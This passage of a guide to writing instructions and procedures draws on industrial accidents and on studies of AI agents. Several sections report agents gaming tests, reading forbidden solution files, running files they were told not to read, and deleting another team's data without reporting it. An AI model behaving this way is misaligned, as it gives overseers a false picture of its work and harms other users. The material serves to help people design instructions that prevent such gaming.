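| Negative or inconclusive result | Out of range: stop and call the supervisor. Meter F-3 and the control-room display differ by more than 2 litres a minute, or the compressor leaves full load: the result is inconclusive; call the supervisor before repeating the test | The technician explains the problem away or tries again |

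The criterion needs a limit on how far the flow may fall during the test. Suppose a first draft asked only for a flow of 45 to 55 litres a minute for half an hour, and the technician took readings of 51, 50, 49, 48, 47, 46 and 45 at five-minute intervals. Every reading is in range, but if the flow keeps falling at that rate, it will be down to 40 litres a minute after another 25 minutes.

If each reading can be wrong by up to 1 litre a minute in either direction, two readings of a steady flow can differ by up to 2 litres a minute. Reading error alone will therefore never make a good repair fail a test that allows a recorded fall of up to 2 litres a minute. However, the test is certain to catch a fall only if the true fall is more than 4 litres a minute.

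Suppose the supervisor wants to rule out any steady decline that would bring the alarm back within a 12-hour shift. The slowest such decline, from 50 litres a minute to 40, is 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83 litres a minute every hour. At that rate, a fall of 4 litres a minute takes 4 ÷ 0.83 = 4.8 hours, so a five-hour test is long enough but a half-hour test is not. A more accurate meter would allow a shorter test.

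An AI agent usually checks completion by running a command, so the instruction should name both the command and the machine to run it on. An agent that measures a website's speed on its own test copy has not tested the live site. If the agent's session ends after an hour, it cannot judge a five-hour test, so the delegator has to assign the final check to a person or a scheduled program.

### The negative-pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

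On 20 April 2010, the crew on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico had to interpret a critical test without a written procedure for doing so. They had finished drilling BP's Macondo well and were preparing to leave it for a smaller rig to complete. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, explains that heavy drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with seawater, which would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 psi. The cement there would then have to keep the oil and gas out.

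Of the tests the crew performed, only the negative-pressure test could show whether this cement would hold. To run this test, a crew temporarily removes the pressure from above, lets out the remaining pressure until the gauge reads zero, and watches for anything leaking into the well. The test succeeds if nothing flows out of the well for a sustained period and no pressure builds up when the well is closed.

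The crew first tried this on the drill pipe, which ran from the rig down into the well. The pressure would not fall below 266 psi, and it jumped to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They found fluid leaking past a rubber seal around the pipe and tightened the seal. On the second attempt the pressure reached zero but climbed back to at least 773 psi. On the third it reached zero and then rose to 1,400 psi.

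Both of BP's supervisors on the rig said that Jason Anderson, who worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, put this down to a "bladder effect". His explanation was that heavy mud above the seal was pressing on it, and the seal was passing that pressure to the drill pipe. A trainee who was there did not recall anyone agreeing or disagreeing. One of the BP supervisors, Don Vidrine, then insisted on repeating the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe between the rig and the wellhead, apparently because BP had named that line in a permit application.

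The kill line passed because its pressure fell to zero and nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes after an initial trickle. The drill pipe still read 1,400 psi, although both pipes led to the same place and so should have shown the same pressure. At 8 p.m. BP's supervisors, in consultation with the crew, declared the test a success. When a senior colleague asked about it at about 9:20, Anderson said, "It went good." The first explosion came at about 9:49, and the disaster killed 11 people.

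The National Commission concluded that only a leak into the well could have caused the 1,400 psi reading. The kill line may have been clogged by an unusual fluid, which BP had ordered made from leftover materials and nobody had thoroughly tested for this use. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) adds that one more attempt to release the drill-pipe pressure at the end would probably have revealed the connection to the reservoir. According to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, one of the two BP supervisors was still defending the bladder effect to senior engineers almost a week after the blowout.

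Neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, and the rules did not require BP to run one. BP and Transocean had no internal procedures for the test and had not formally trained their staff in it. BP's team on shore had sent the rig a list of steps that morning, but no specific procedure for the test. BP also did not have, or enforce, a rule requiring staff to call shore about confusing data.

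The crew seem to have known what a pass looked like on a single gauge, but they had no written rule for two gauges that disagreed. One might have read:

> Watch both the drill pipe and the kill line. If either one flows or builds up pressure, the test has failed. If their readings differ, do not continue, even if you can explain the difference. Call the engineer on shore.

The words "even if you can explain the difference" matter most here, because the crew did have an explanation. The rule might not have worked. The National Commission considered the readings unambiguous and thought the crew had assumed from the start that the well could not be flowing. People that confident might also have found reasons not to follow a written rule. But the Commission also thought that a call to shore might have prevented the blowout.

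The test was one of several causes. The cement failed, and later laboratory work by Chevron strongly suggested that its recipe was unstable. BP chose to remove the mud before installing a second barrier. The crew missed later warnings, including a pressure rise of about 250 psi while the pumps were off, and the blowout preventer, a stack of emergency valves on the seabed, did not seal the well. The Commission traced most of these failures to poor management at BP, Transocean and the cement contractor, Halliburton. A test that seems to pass also gives limited assurance. Four months earlier, on another Transocean rig in the North Sea, a crew had declared a similar test successful before the barrier failed.

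### Meeting the criterion without achieving the objective

BP made a different mistake with an earlier criterion for the same cement. A team of contractors was on the rig, ready to examine the cement with instruments. BP decided whether it needed them mainly by checking whether any fluid had been lost while the crew pumped the cement. None had, so BP sent the team home. The absence of losses was good evidence that the cement had not escaped into cracks in the rock, but it was little evidence of where the cement had ended up or whether it had stayed stable.

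Changing the test can have a similar effect. Halliburton's laboratory tested the foamed cement in April, and the first result indicated that it was unstable. Staff then doubled the preparation time to three hours and ran another test, which the cement arguably passed. Halliburton argued that its staff had run the first test improperly, but the National Commission found no sign that they had chosen the longer time through disciplined technical analysis. A delegator can guard against this by fixing the test conditions in advance and asking for every result, including failures.

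AI agents do the same kind of thing when they hack a reward. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from tests of how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios itself, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat on a particular job.

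Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Judged only by the amount of space freed, which is easy to measure, the agent did well. The instruction "Free 8,000 MB without deleting any file that another team is using" would have made avoiding this harm part of the test of completion.

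### How much does the wording change?

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench* with programming tasks that no honest agent could complete. They took ordinary tasks with a written specification and changed the automatic tests to contradict it. In one set, for example, two tests required different answers to the same question. Any agent whose program passed must therefore have cheated, perhaps by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

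The agents received one of four versions of the instructions, all of which banned modifying the tests. Under the loosest, the agent had to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Under the strictest, it had to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and it was not allowed to shape its code to fit the tests. Cheating rates were much lower under the strictest version than under the loosest, at 1% instead of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 33% instead of over 85% for o3, an older OpenAI model. Performance on the original, solvable tasks did not change significantly.

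The effect was much smaller on harder tasks that involved several files. GPT-5 cheated in 66% of these tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55% to 50%. One reason may be that the harness kept returning failed work for another attempt, even though the strict prompt told the agent to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the session by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, but the results for GPT-5 and o3 suggest that an instruction to stop is more useful when the executor has a way to stop.

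These models are now old, but a 2026 experiment also found large effects. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, placed an "admin" folder containing the solution and the hidden tests in the working area of 89 computing tasks. A monitoring program recorded whenever an agent opened these files. Five agents worked with no warning or with one of four added instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent opened the files.

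| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | "Avoid the information leak" | "Do not access solution or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The column headings shorten the instructions. For the first four models, the average fell from about a third of runs to about 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded only when the instruction named the files or the folder. Its rate rose from 41 of 86 runs to 52 of 87 with the vaguest warning, but chance could plausibly produce that difference.

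The "no warning" column probably overstates dishonesty. The readme file in the folder described the contents but did not forbid anyone to open them, at least in the text that Roth and colleagues reproduce. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts behaviour as cheating when a model leaves its permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. By that standard, some of the unwarned agents may have been using the resources they found rather than cheating. If so, a specific ban works partly by removing the ambiguity about whether agents may open the files.

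Telling a model not to cheat does not always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates with and without such an instruction. On impossible coding problems, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20.0%. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

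### Does stating a criterion invite gaming?

A delegator might think it safer to keep the criterion secret, because an executor cannot aim at a target it does not know. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives this view some support. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. But the 33% figure does not show how much of the cheating came from telling agents the criterion, since agents may also cheat on tests that nobody has mentioned.

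*ImpossibleBench* allows a rough comparison between its two loosest prompts, only one of which included the words "and pass all tests". GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with both. Rates that high could hide an effect of the wording, and the agents could see the tests with either prompt. Still, removing the criterion from the instruction clearly did not solve the problem. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original tasks.

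People and AI agents both need a test of completion so they can check their work. A technician who does not know the required flow cannot tell whether a new strainer has worked. Guidance on Claude Fable 5 that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recommends giving the model success criteria to check its results against.

It is better to state the purpose, the test of completion and the forbidden shortcuts together, because the purpose covers shortcuts that the writer did not foresee. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, quotes an example from Anthropic's tests in which the model got around a ban on modifying something by an indirect route. Anthropic found that the model stopped doing this when the policy explained that it was meant to prevent any path to modification.

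Explicit bans are useful when the writer can foresee the shortcut, as the results for "Do not access solution or tests" suggest. But an executor can read them too narrowly. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told "Don't read the content of admin/" but ran the files in the folder, reasoning that the ban covered only reading them. That interpretation would have been harder to justify if the instruction had been "Do not open, copy or run anything in admin/, because we want to know whether you can solve this alone."

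The instruction also needs to specify whether the objective or the criterion takes priority if they conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) does this for programming: "If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes priority". It then tells the agent to leave that test failing and explain the conflict in its report.

The evidence for combining all three parts is indirect. The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* changed several things at once, so we cannot tell which of them reduced the cheating. Where a shortcut would be dangerous, the delegator should also block it, for instance by making test files read-only or locking the alarm's settings. However, Zhong and colleagues found that agents with read-only tests could still write code that recognised the tests.

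For the compressor, the full instruction might be:

> Keep compressor C-1 from overheating. Its cooling-water alarm has sounded three times this week because strainer S-3 is clogged. Replace strainer S-3 today. You may stop the compressor for up to one hour. Then run the compressor at full load for five hours and write down the reading on flow meter F-3 at the start and every 30 minutes. Every reading must be between 45 and 55 litres a minute, and the last must be no more than 2 litres a minute below the first. Give all the readings to the shift supervisor, who decides whether the repair has worked. If a reading is out of range, if meter F-3 and the control-room display differ by more than 2 litres a minute, or if the compressor leaves full load, call the shift supervisor. Do not restart the test without approval. Do not silence the alarm or change its setting of 40 litres a minute.

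The text does not forbid opening a bypass valve that sends water through the meter but around the compressor. Doing so would produce perfect readings, but a technician who has read the first sentence would know not to.

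## How should steps and decision points be written?

American nuclear plants used to have a separate emergency procedure for each type of accident, so operators had to diagnose the accident before choosing a procedure. On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misdiagnosed one. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The valve's indicator light had gone out, but this only meant that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators also expected a leak to make the water level fall, but the level they could see, in a tank connected to the reactor, was rising. They concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before someone shut a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

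The alternative is to organise the procedure by safety function. Operators first check the few things that keep radioactive material contained, such as core cooling, and restore any that are failing. They can look for the cause later. According to *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, a task force on the accident saw a need for such procedures that also drew on technical writing and human factors, the study of how people use equipment. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, noted that some emergencies involved many actions and decisions. In its 1982 guidelines, NUREG-0899, it recommended that every plant have its own guide for writing emergency procedures.

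One such guide is Nebraska Public Power District's *Guideline for Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (1984), for the Cooper nuclear plant. It divides the work by plant area and by what operators must control there, such as reactor vessel pressure or hydrogen in the containment. Operators start a procedure in response to alarms, readings and other signs they can observe. According to Nuclear Engineering International, owners of boiling-water reactors still use procedures based on instrument readings, and these procedures also cover failure sequences that analysts consider very improbable.

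This approach still depends on the instruments. The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel itself, so a better procedure would have had to use temperature and pressure to show that the core was losing its cooling. The approach can also be slower than a specific remedy when the cause is obvious. The Point Lepreau plant in Canada therefore kept both kinds of procedure, according to *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State* by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues. Its operators use an event-specific procedure if they recognise the cause and one exists. Another set of procedures covers cases where critical safety readings are out of bounds.

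The same choice comes up for an AI agent that looks after an online shop. Its instructions could list a response to each known fault, but a new fault would match none of them. A step based on function would cover it: "IF fewer than 95 of the last 100 payments succeeded, THEN switch to the backup payment provider and call the duty engineer."

### Writing a single step

The U.S. Department of Energy guide has a long chapter on action steps. Almost three decades later, Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte (2021) kept most of its rules in *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide*, written for Sandia National Laboratories. The guides give few reasons for their rules, but most are easy to infer.

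A step should start with a command verb, as in "Open valve V-31", so that the executor knows immediately what kind of action to take. "Valve V-31 shall be open" could be an order to open the valve or a description of how it should already be.

The object comes next, named exactly as it is labeled in the facility. Nebraska Public Power District's writers instead use the names that operators use in conversation, even if these differ from the engraved labels. That may be quicker for a crew that has worked together for years, but a contractor or an AI agent hasn't learned the nicknames, so the label or exact file name is safer for them.

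Each step should contain one action. A technician who has to leave after the first half of "Shut valve V-31 and open drain D-3" cannot mark the step as half done. The Department of Energy guide allows several verbs with the same object, as in "Sign, date, and transmit" a form. But if two actions each need a signature, they must be separate steps, because a single signature would not show whether the person had done both.

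If a step applies to three or more objects, they should be listed with a box beside each. Greenwald-Yarnell and colleagues give the example of tightening V1, V2, V4 and V5. A list lets the worker see that V3 is not included, whereas the shorter "Tighten V1 to V5" would lead the worker to tighten V3 as well.

Measurements in a step and acceptance criteria both need a range, because a needle rarely rests exactly on one value. Nebraska Public Power District's writers state the limits, "35 to 45", rather than "40 ± 5", so that nobody has to add or subtract during an emergency. Numbers should match the instrument's units and precision.

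No step should run across two pages. Otherwise, someone might read "Open drain D-3" at the bottom of one page and act before seeing "by a quarter turn" on the next. An AI agent can make a similar mistake if its harness loads a long file in pieces and splits a step between them. Short, numbered steps make this less likely, as does a harness that divides the file only between steps.

A job may need more detail than an experienced worker wants to read. The Department of Energy guide handles this with a main step, such as "Remove strainer S-3", followed by substeps for each valve and bolt. An expert can understand the purpose from the main step, while a newcomer can follow the substeps. The guide discourages a third level, and writers who need one should divide the section instead.

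The reason for an action is worth recording, as the Los Alamos drums showed, but it can go outside the command. The Cooper plant's emergency procedures put it in the right-hand column or on the facing page, which keeps the steps short enough to read under pressure. Warnings also go outside the command, immediately before the step they concern.

### Writing a condition

A decision point needs a condition and an action, and the condition should come first. In "Start compressor C-1 if the flow is above 45 litres a minute", the executor reads the command before the condition. If a colleague is reading the procedure aloud, the executor's hand may already be on the switch when they hear the condition. "IF the flow is above 45 litres a minute, THEN start compressor C-1" avoids this.

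IF and WHEN need different meanings. The Department of Energy guide lists both without explaining the difference, but Nebraska Public Power District defines them. It uses IF for a condition that may or may not be true when the executor reaches the step, and WHEN for an event that the executor expects and waits for.

Suppose an AI agent reaches the instruction "IF the job queue is empty, THEN shut down server db-03" while three jobs are still running. It should skip the shutdown and move on to the next step. If the instruction said WHEN instead of IF, the agent should wait for the jobs to finish and then shut down the server. Everyday English doesn't distinguish the two words this sharply, so the delegator should define them in the instruction.

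A wait also needs a limit, in case the queue never empties. The agent's instruction could continue: "IF the queue is not empty by 04:00, THEN leave server db-03 on and call the database administrator." Where possible, the action should depend on the state of the equipment rather than on elapsed time. "WHEN gauge G-3 reads 0 psig, THEN remove the cover" is safer than "Wait ten minutes, then remove the cover", because a partly blocked drain may take twenty.

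Some conditions apply across several steps. For example, a technician may have to shut down a pump if its temperature exceeds 80 °C at any point between steps 9 and 17. An ordinary IF at step 9 covers only the moment when the technician reads it. The Department of Energy guide tells writers to state which steps such a condition covers, put it where it first applies, repeat it as needed, and state when it ends.

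The guide bans "unless", "except", "but" and "only" from conditions. These words often leave half of the decision unstated. "Do not open the hatch unless gauge G-4 reads zero" forbids opening the hatch early, but it does not tell anyone to open it at zero. The approved form, "WHEN gauge G-4 reads 0 psig, THEN open the hatch", gives the order but does not expressly forbid opening the hatch early. If opening it early could injure someone, the writer should include both the order and the ban.

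The guide also recommends positive conditions, such as "IF the valve is open", over negative ones, such as "IF the valve is NOT closed". This works for a switch with two positions, but a valve can be half open, and some readers will not count that as "open". "IF the valve is fully or partly open" is longer but covers every position except closed.

Mixing AND and OR leaves the grouping unclear, as in "Shut V-1 and V-2 or V-3". The guide's bad example is "IF condition A OR condition B AND condition C". Its correction adds a comma after B and moves "AND condition C" to a new line, so that C is always necessary. Most programming languages would group the original differently, as A or (B and C). The comma and line break are also easy to lose when someone reads the step over a radio or pastes it into a message. A numbered list is more reliable: "IF both of these are true: (1) A or B; (2) C".

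The word OR can be ambiguous on its own, because some people take it to mean one or the other but not both. In the Cooper plant's procedures, OR always means one or the other or both, and a writer who means only one must add "but not both".

### Endings, loops and jumps

A procedure should make clear what to do after every outcome of a check or decision. By convention, an executor who finds an IF condition false goes to the next step. That is fine for "IF the plug piece is not clean, THEN wipe it", since a clean piece needs no action. It is dangerous after a check that has to pass. If a procedure says only "Check that drain D-3 is open", a technician following the convention will go on to the next step even if the drain is stuck shut. The Department of Energy guide therefore has writers include what to do when a check fails.

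Loops also need an exit. The guide gives "Vary input signal until switch SW-1-7 trips" as a model, but a broken switch will never trip. Another of its examples gives the worker 20 minutes to complete a sequence of steps and makes them start again if they take too long, with no limit on attempts. A person will probably give up and ask for help eventually. An AI agent may continue until it runs out of time or money. Adding "Make at most three attempts. IF the third fails, THEN call the shift supervisor" solves the problem for both.

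The guide strongly discourages jumps to other documents. Someone sent to step 14 of another procedure may miss a precaution on its first page or a preparation in step 3. Before using a jump, the writer should check whether the steps could be copied in instead. If they can't, the writer must give the exact procedure and step to jump to and, if the executor has to come back, state in the same step where to return.

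When steps are copied, someone has to update every copy if the original changes, so a jump may be better for a long procedure that changes often. If an AI agent will follow the jump, the delegator should also check that the agent's tools can open the other document, and specify the last step to perform there so that the agent does not carry out the rest.

### Untangling a sentence

Suppose the technician from the compressor example has fitted the new strainer and finds this line in the procedure: "Restart the compressor unless the flow is low or the water is hot and the standby pump is off, in which case call the supervisor."

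The line could mean "call if the flow is low, or if the water is hot while the standby pump is off". It could also mean "call if the standby pump is off and either the flow is low or the water is hot". The readings differ when the flow is low and the standby pump is on. In that case, a technician following the second reading would not call and would start a compressor that lacks cooling water.

Only someone who knows the machine can choose between them. Here the supervisor explains that low flow always rules out a restart, but that hot water is acceptable if the standby pump is on, because the pump will cool it down. The writer also needs numbers for "low" and "hot". The result could be:

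> 1. Read flow meter F-3.
> 2. IF meter F-3 shows no reading or a flow outside 45 to 55 litres a minute, THEN call the shift supervisor and end this procedure.
> 3. Read water thermometer T-3.
> 4. IF thermometer T-3 shows no reading, THEN call the shift supervisor and end this procedure.
> 5. IF thermometer T-3 shows more than 30 °C AND standby pump P-2 is off, THEN call the shift supervisor and end this procedure.
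> 6. Start compressor C-1.

The writer can check the steps by counting the possible situations. The flow is either acceptable or not (a dead meter counts as unacceptable), the thermometer shows hot water, cool water or nothing, and the pump is on or off, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Six end at step 2, two at step 4 and one at step 5, and the other three lead to a restart. Every combination therefore leads to exactly one action, including those with a broken instrument, which the original sentence did not cover.

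Three yes-or-no conditions give 2³ = 8 combinations, but ten give 1,024, which is too many to check by hand. A decision that depends on that many conditions should probably go to a person with the right expertise or to a tested program.

### Steps, tables and flowcharts

The same decision fits in a table:

| Flow at F-3 (litres a minute) | Water at T-3 | Pump P-2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside 45 to 55, or no reading | Any | On or off | Call the shift supervisor |
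| 45 to 55 | No reading | On or off | Call the shift supervisor |
| 45 to 55 | Above 30 °C | Off | Call the shift supervisor |
| 45 to 55 | Above 30 °C | On | Start compressor C-1 |
| 45 to 55 | 30 °C or below | On or off | Start compressor C-1 |

Gaps are easier to find in a table than in a paragraph, because a missing combination of conditions is a missing row. The Department of Energy guide suggests a table or a list for three or more conditions. A table is less useful for showing the order of work, however. This one does not show that the technician can stop after a bad flow reading without checking the thermometer.

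A flowchart shows the order of steps and makes loops and dead ends visible. But each box has little room for details such as valve numbers, and a large chart is hard to follow while operating equipment. In the Cooper plant's procedures, a flowchart can go on the facing page to clarify the written steps. Text or a table is usually safer for an AI agent, which might misread an arrow in a picture.

Ordinary prose works for explaining the purpose of a job and the reasons behind it, and for stating a single simple condition. It becomes risky when the reader has to extract several conditions from a paragraph and remember them, as in the compressor sentence. Experiments that compare these formats come later in the report.

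### The two-column format

An operator in an emergency needs to know what should happen after each action and what to do if it doesn't. Nebraska Public Power District's emergency procedures list the action and its expected indications in the left column, and the action to take if those indications do not appear in the right column. At many plants, the right column is headed "Response Not Obtained".

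This simplified example follows the format, with invented equipment and procedure numbers:

| Action and expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| **1.** Check that the reactor has shut down: all rod-bottom lights ON; reactor power falling. | Press both manual shutdown buttons. IF all rod-bottom lights are ON AND power is falling, THEN go to step 2. IF any rod-bottom light is off OR power is not falling, THEN exit this procedure and enter E-9 (Reactor Fails to Shut Down) at step 1. |
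| **2.** Check that cooling pump P-7 is running: pump light ON; flow above 400 litres a minute. | Start pump P-7 by hand. IF the light is ON AND the flow is above 400 litres a minute, THEN go to step 3. IF the light is off OR the flow is 400 litres a minute or less, THEN start pump P-8 and go to step 4. |

The operator reads straight down the left column if everything works. When a response is missing, the right column gives the remedy beside the step, followed by where to go next. An empty cell on the right also shows the writer that nobody has decided what happens if the check fails.

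Filling in the right column for every action would make the procedure much longer. The Cooper plant's writers use that column for steps where the operator verifies, observes or monitors something. They don't have to state the expected results of routine tasks.

The format suits AI agents because an agent normally receives the output of each command it runs. The left column might be "Copy database 'orders' to server db-07. Expected: 48 tables on both servers." The right column might be "Do not delete anything. Report the names of the missing tables and end the task." Without the right-column entry, the agent might try its own repair, such as copying the missing tables from an old backup.

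### Keeping one's place

A technician who answers the phone between steps 11 and 12 may then skip step 12 or repeat step 11. Place-keeping, which means marking each step when it is complete, helps prevent these errors. The mark is usually a ticked box, but some steps need initials instead, and the most critical may need initials from a second person who has independently checked the result. At a hold point, work stops until an inspector has signed.

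Conditional steps need a mark to show that the condition did not apply. Without one, a blank box beside "IF the outside temperature is 39 °F or below, THEN turn on the heating" could mean that the worker found the day was warm or that the worker missed the step. The Department of Energy guide has the worker write "N/A" in the first case, so that a blank always means unfinished work.

A computer-based procedure can mark the current step, check a reading against its limits and show only the branch that applies, which makes page numbers and some layout rules unnecessary. *Dynamic Procedures Writer's Manual* (McCord, Oxstrand and Burke, 2023) lists the mistakes that such procedures are meant to prevent, including skipped steps, steps out of order and work on the wrong equipment. McCord and colleagues expect computer-based procedures to reduce the probability of human error "dramatically", but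 give no error rates. The Procedure Professionals Association now has a separate manual for writing these procedures.

If a programmer enters a limit or branch incorrectly in a computer-based procedure, a user who sees only the resulting step is less likely to notice the error. The full logic should therefore stay available to anyone who wants to check it.

An AI agent can use a checklist file or its harness to keep track of its place in a procedure. The harness could send one step at a time, releasing the next only after a separate program has checked the result. That is safer than letting the agent tick its own boxes, because a tick doesn't prove that the step was finished. A person's signature has the same limitation, as an accident in January 2024 showed.

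### The Boeing 737-9 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

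The bolts had been in place when the fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff recorded five faulty rivets beside the plug, which the fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to replace. A Spirit contractor recorded on 6 September that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit said the contractor had confused the aircraft with another one. To replace the rivets, workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug.

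Boeing's rules required a removal record before anyone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection, but nobody created one for the plug. The record would have listed the steps for reinstalling the plug and its bolts, and required a quality inspection afterwards. The plug was open by the morning of 18 September, and somebody closed it on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on duty. A photograph staff exchanged that evening shows the closed plug with three of the bolts missing and the fourth position out of view.

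Boeing's instruction on when to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long and linked to several other instructions. It had more exceptions than directions for when a record was needed. It also included a decision tree, but that was not enough to make it usable. Boeing executives described it as unwieldy and complex, and problems with following it went back at least ten years. The NTSB concluded that it was not clear, concise or easy enough to use for workers to decide correctly and consistently. The investigators reasoned that someone struggling with such a text may be more likely to conclude wrongly that no record is needed.

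This does not prove that the wording caused the mistake. The NTSB never found out who opened the plug, so nobody knows whether that person misread the instruction, ignored it or never looked at it. At least one manager understood the rule and wrote in the factory's messaging system on 17 September that any removal needed a record first. The NTSB's probable cause includes inadequate training and oversight as well as inadequate guidance. The only door team member who had opened plugs before was on leave on both days. Between 2022 and September 2023, the factory recorded opening or removing a plug on six aircraft. At a production rate of about 30 a month, that is roughly one aircraft in a hundred, so few workers could have learned the job through practice.

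The signatures did not reveal the error either. On 20 September, an inspector gave the final approval for the insulation work in that area. She later explained that this approval meant checking that the rivet repair steps were signed, not looking at the aircraft. Nobody had created a removal record, so there was no unsigned step for the bolts that she could have noticed.

In June 2024 Boeing revised the instruction, added training and changed its software so that only people who had completed the training could start a removal record. These changes may improve the records, but they do not stop someone from opening a plug without starting a record. The NTSB recommended that Boeing make sure future revisions are clear and concise.

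The main rule could be short (this version is an illustration, not Boeing's text):

> Before you open, loosen, move or remove a part that has passed inspection, create a removal record.
>
> IF the part is on the list of exceptions on this page, THEN you do not need a record.
>
> IF you are not sure, THEN create a record.

A worker who reads only the first sentence of this version still does the safe thing. Boeing would have to accept some unnecessary records and keep the exceptions to one page. The rule could still help only a worker who read it before touching the plug. A label on the plug itself, reading "Create a removal record before opening", might have reached a worker who never opened the manual.

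## How should hazards, limits and authorisation be stated?

The worker would have seen a label on the door plug just before opening it. Warnings in a written procedure likewise need to appear just before the step they apply to. An instruction for dangerous work also has to state how far the work may go and who has permission to do it.

### Warnings, cautions and notes

The U.S. Department of Energy guide uses "warning" for danger to people, "caution" for damage to equipment or products, and "note" for useful information that involves neither. The American ANSI Z535 series of standards for product labels grades these hazard words by how badly someone could be hurt, so "caution" there means a risk of minor or moderate injury. A contractor who moves between the two systems could misjudge a danger, so the delegator should define the words.

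Under the guide, a warning contains the hazard, the consequence of ignoring it and any critical time. Many product warnings also include how to avoid the danger. The executor needs that information too, but the guide keeps actions out of warnings. The technician replacing strainer S-3 shows why. Suppose the strainer holds water at up to 60 psig until someone drains it, and the procedure has this text before the step for removing the cover:

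> WARNING: Strainer S-3 holds water at up to 60 psig. Open drain D-3 before you remove the cover.

Opening the drain has no step number here and no box to tick. A technician who has seen the warning twenty times may go straight to the next numbered step, and a supervisor who checks the ticks afterwards will find nothing missing. It is safer to separate the danger from the actions:

> 4. Open drain D-3.
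>
> WARNING: Strainer S-3 may still hold water at up to 60 psig, because drain D-3 can clog. If you loosen the cover under pressure, it can fly off and kill you.
>
> 5. WHEN gauge G-3 reads 0 psig, THEN remove the cover. IF gauge G-3 does not read 0 psig within 20 minutes, THEN leave the cover on and call the shift supervisor.

Steps 4 and 5 now include the actions that avoid the danger, and the technician has to tick them off. The warning explains why the wait in step 5 matters.

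Notes can also contain hidden actions. In the guide's example, a note about a timed test mentions in passing that fluid "is collected" from a hose into a measuring cylinder. Somebody has to hold the cylinder, so this is an action even though it is worded as background. The corrected version has a short note about the timing, followed by a step that begins "Collect fluid".

Bans are harder to place because some apply throughout the job. The guide's sample welding procedure lists "Do not bring filled reservoirs into Building 618" among its general precautions, although the guide's rule excludes user actions from that section. The front of the procedure seems a sensible place for such a ban, as long as a later step also catches the mistake if someone misses the ban. In the sample, the worker later checks that each reservoir is empty.

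A warning should come immediately before the step it concerns, on the same page. A technician who reads it after the step may already have loosened the cover, and one who read it ten pages earlier may have forgotten it. If a danger lasts throughout the job or recurs, the guide recommends describing it at the front and repeating the warning at each step it affects. For an AI agent, the warning should be in the same message or part of the file as the step.

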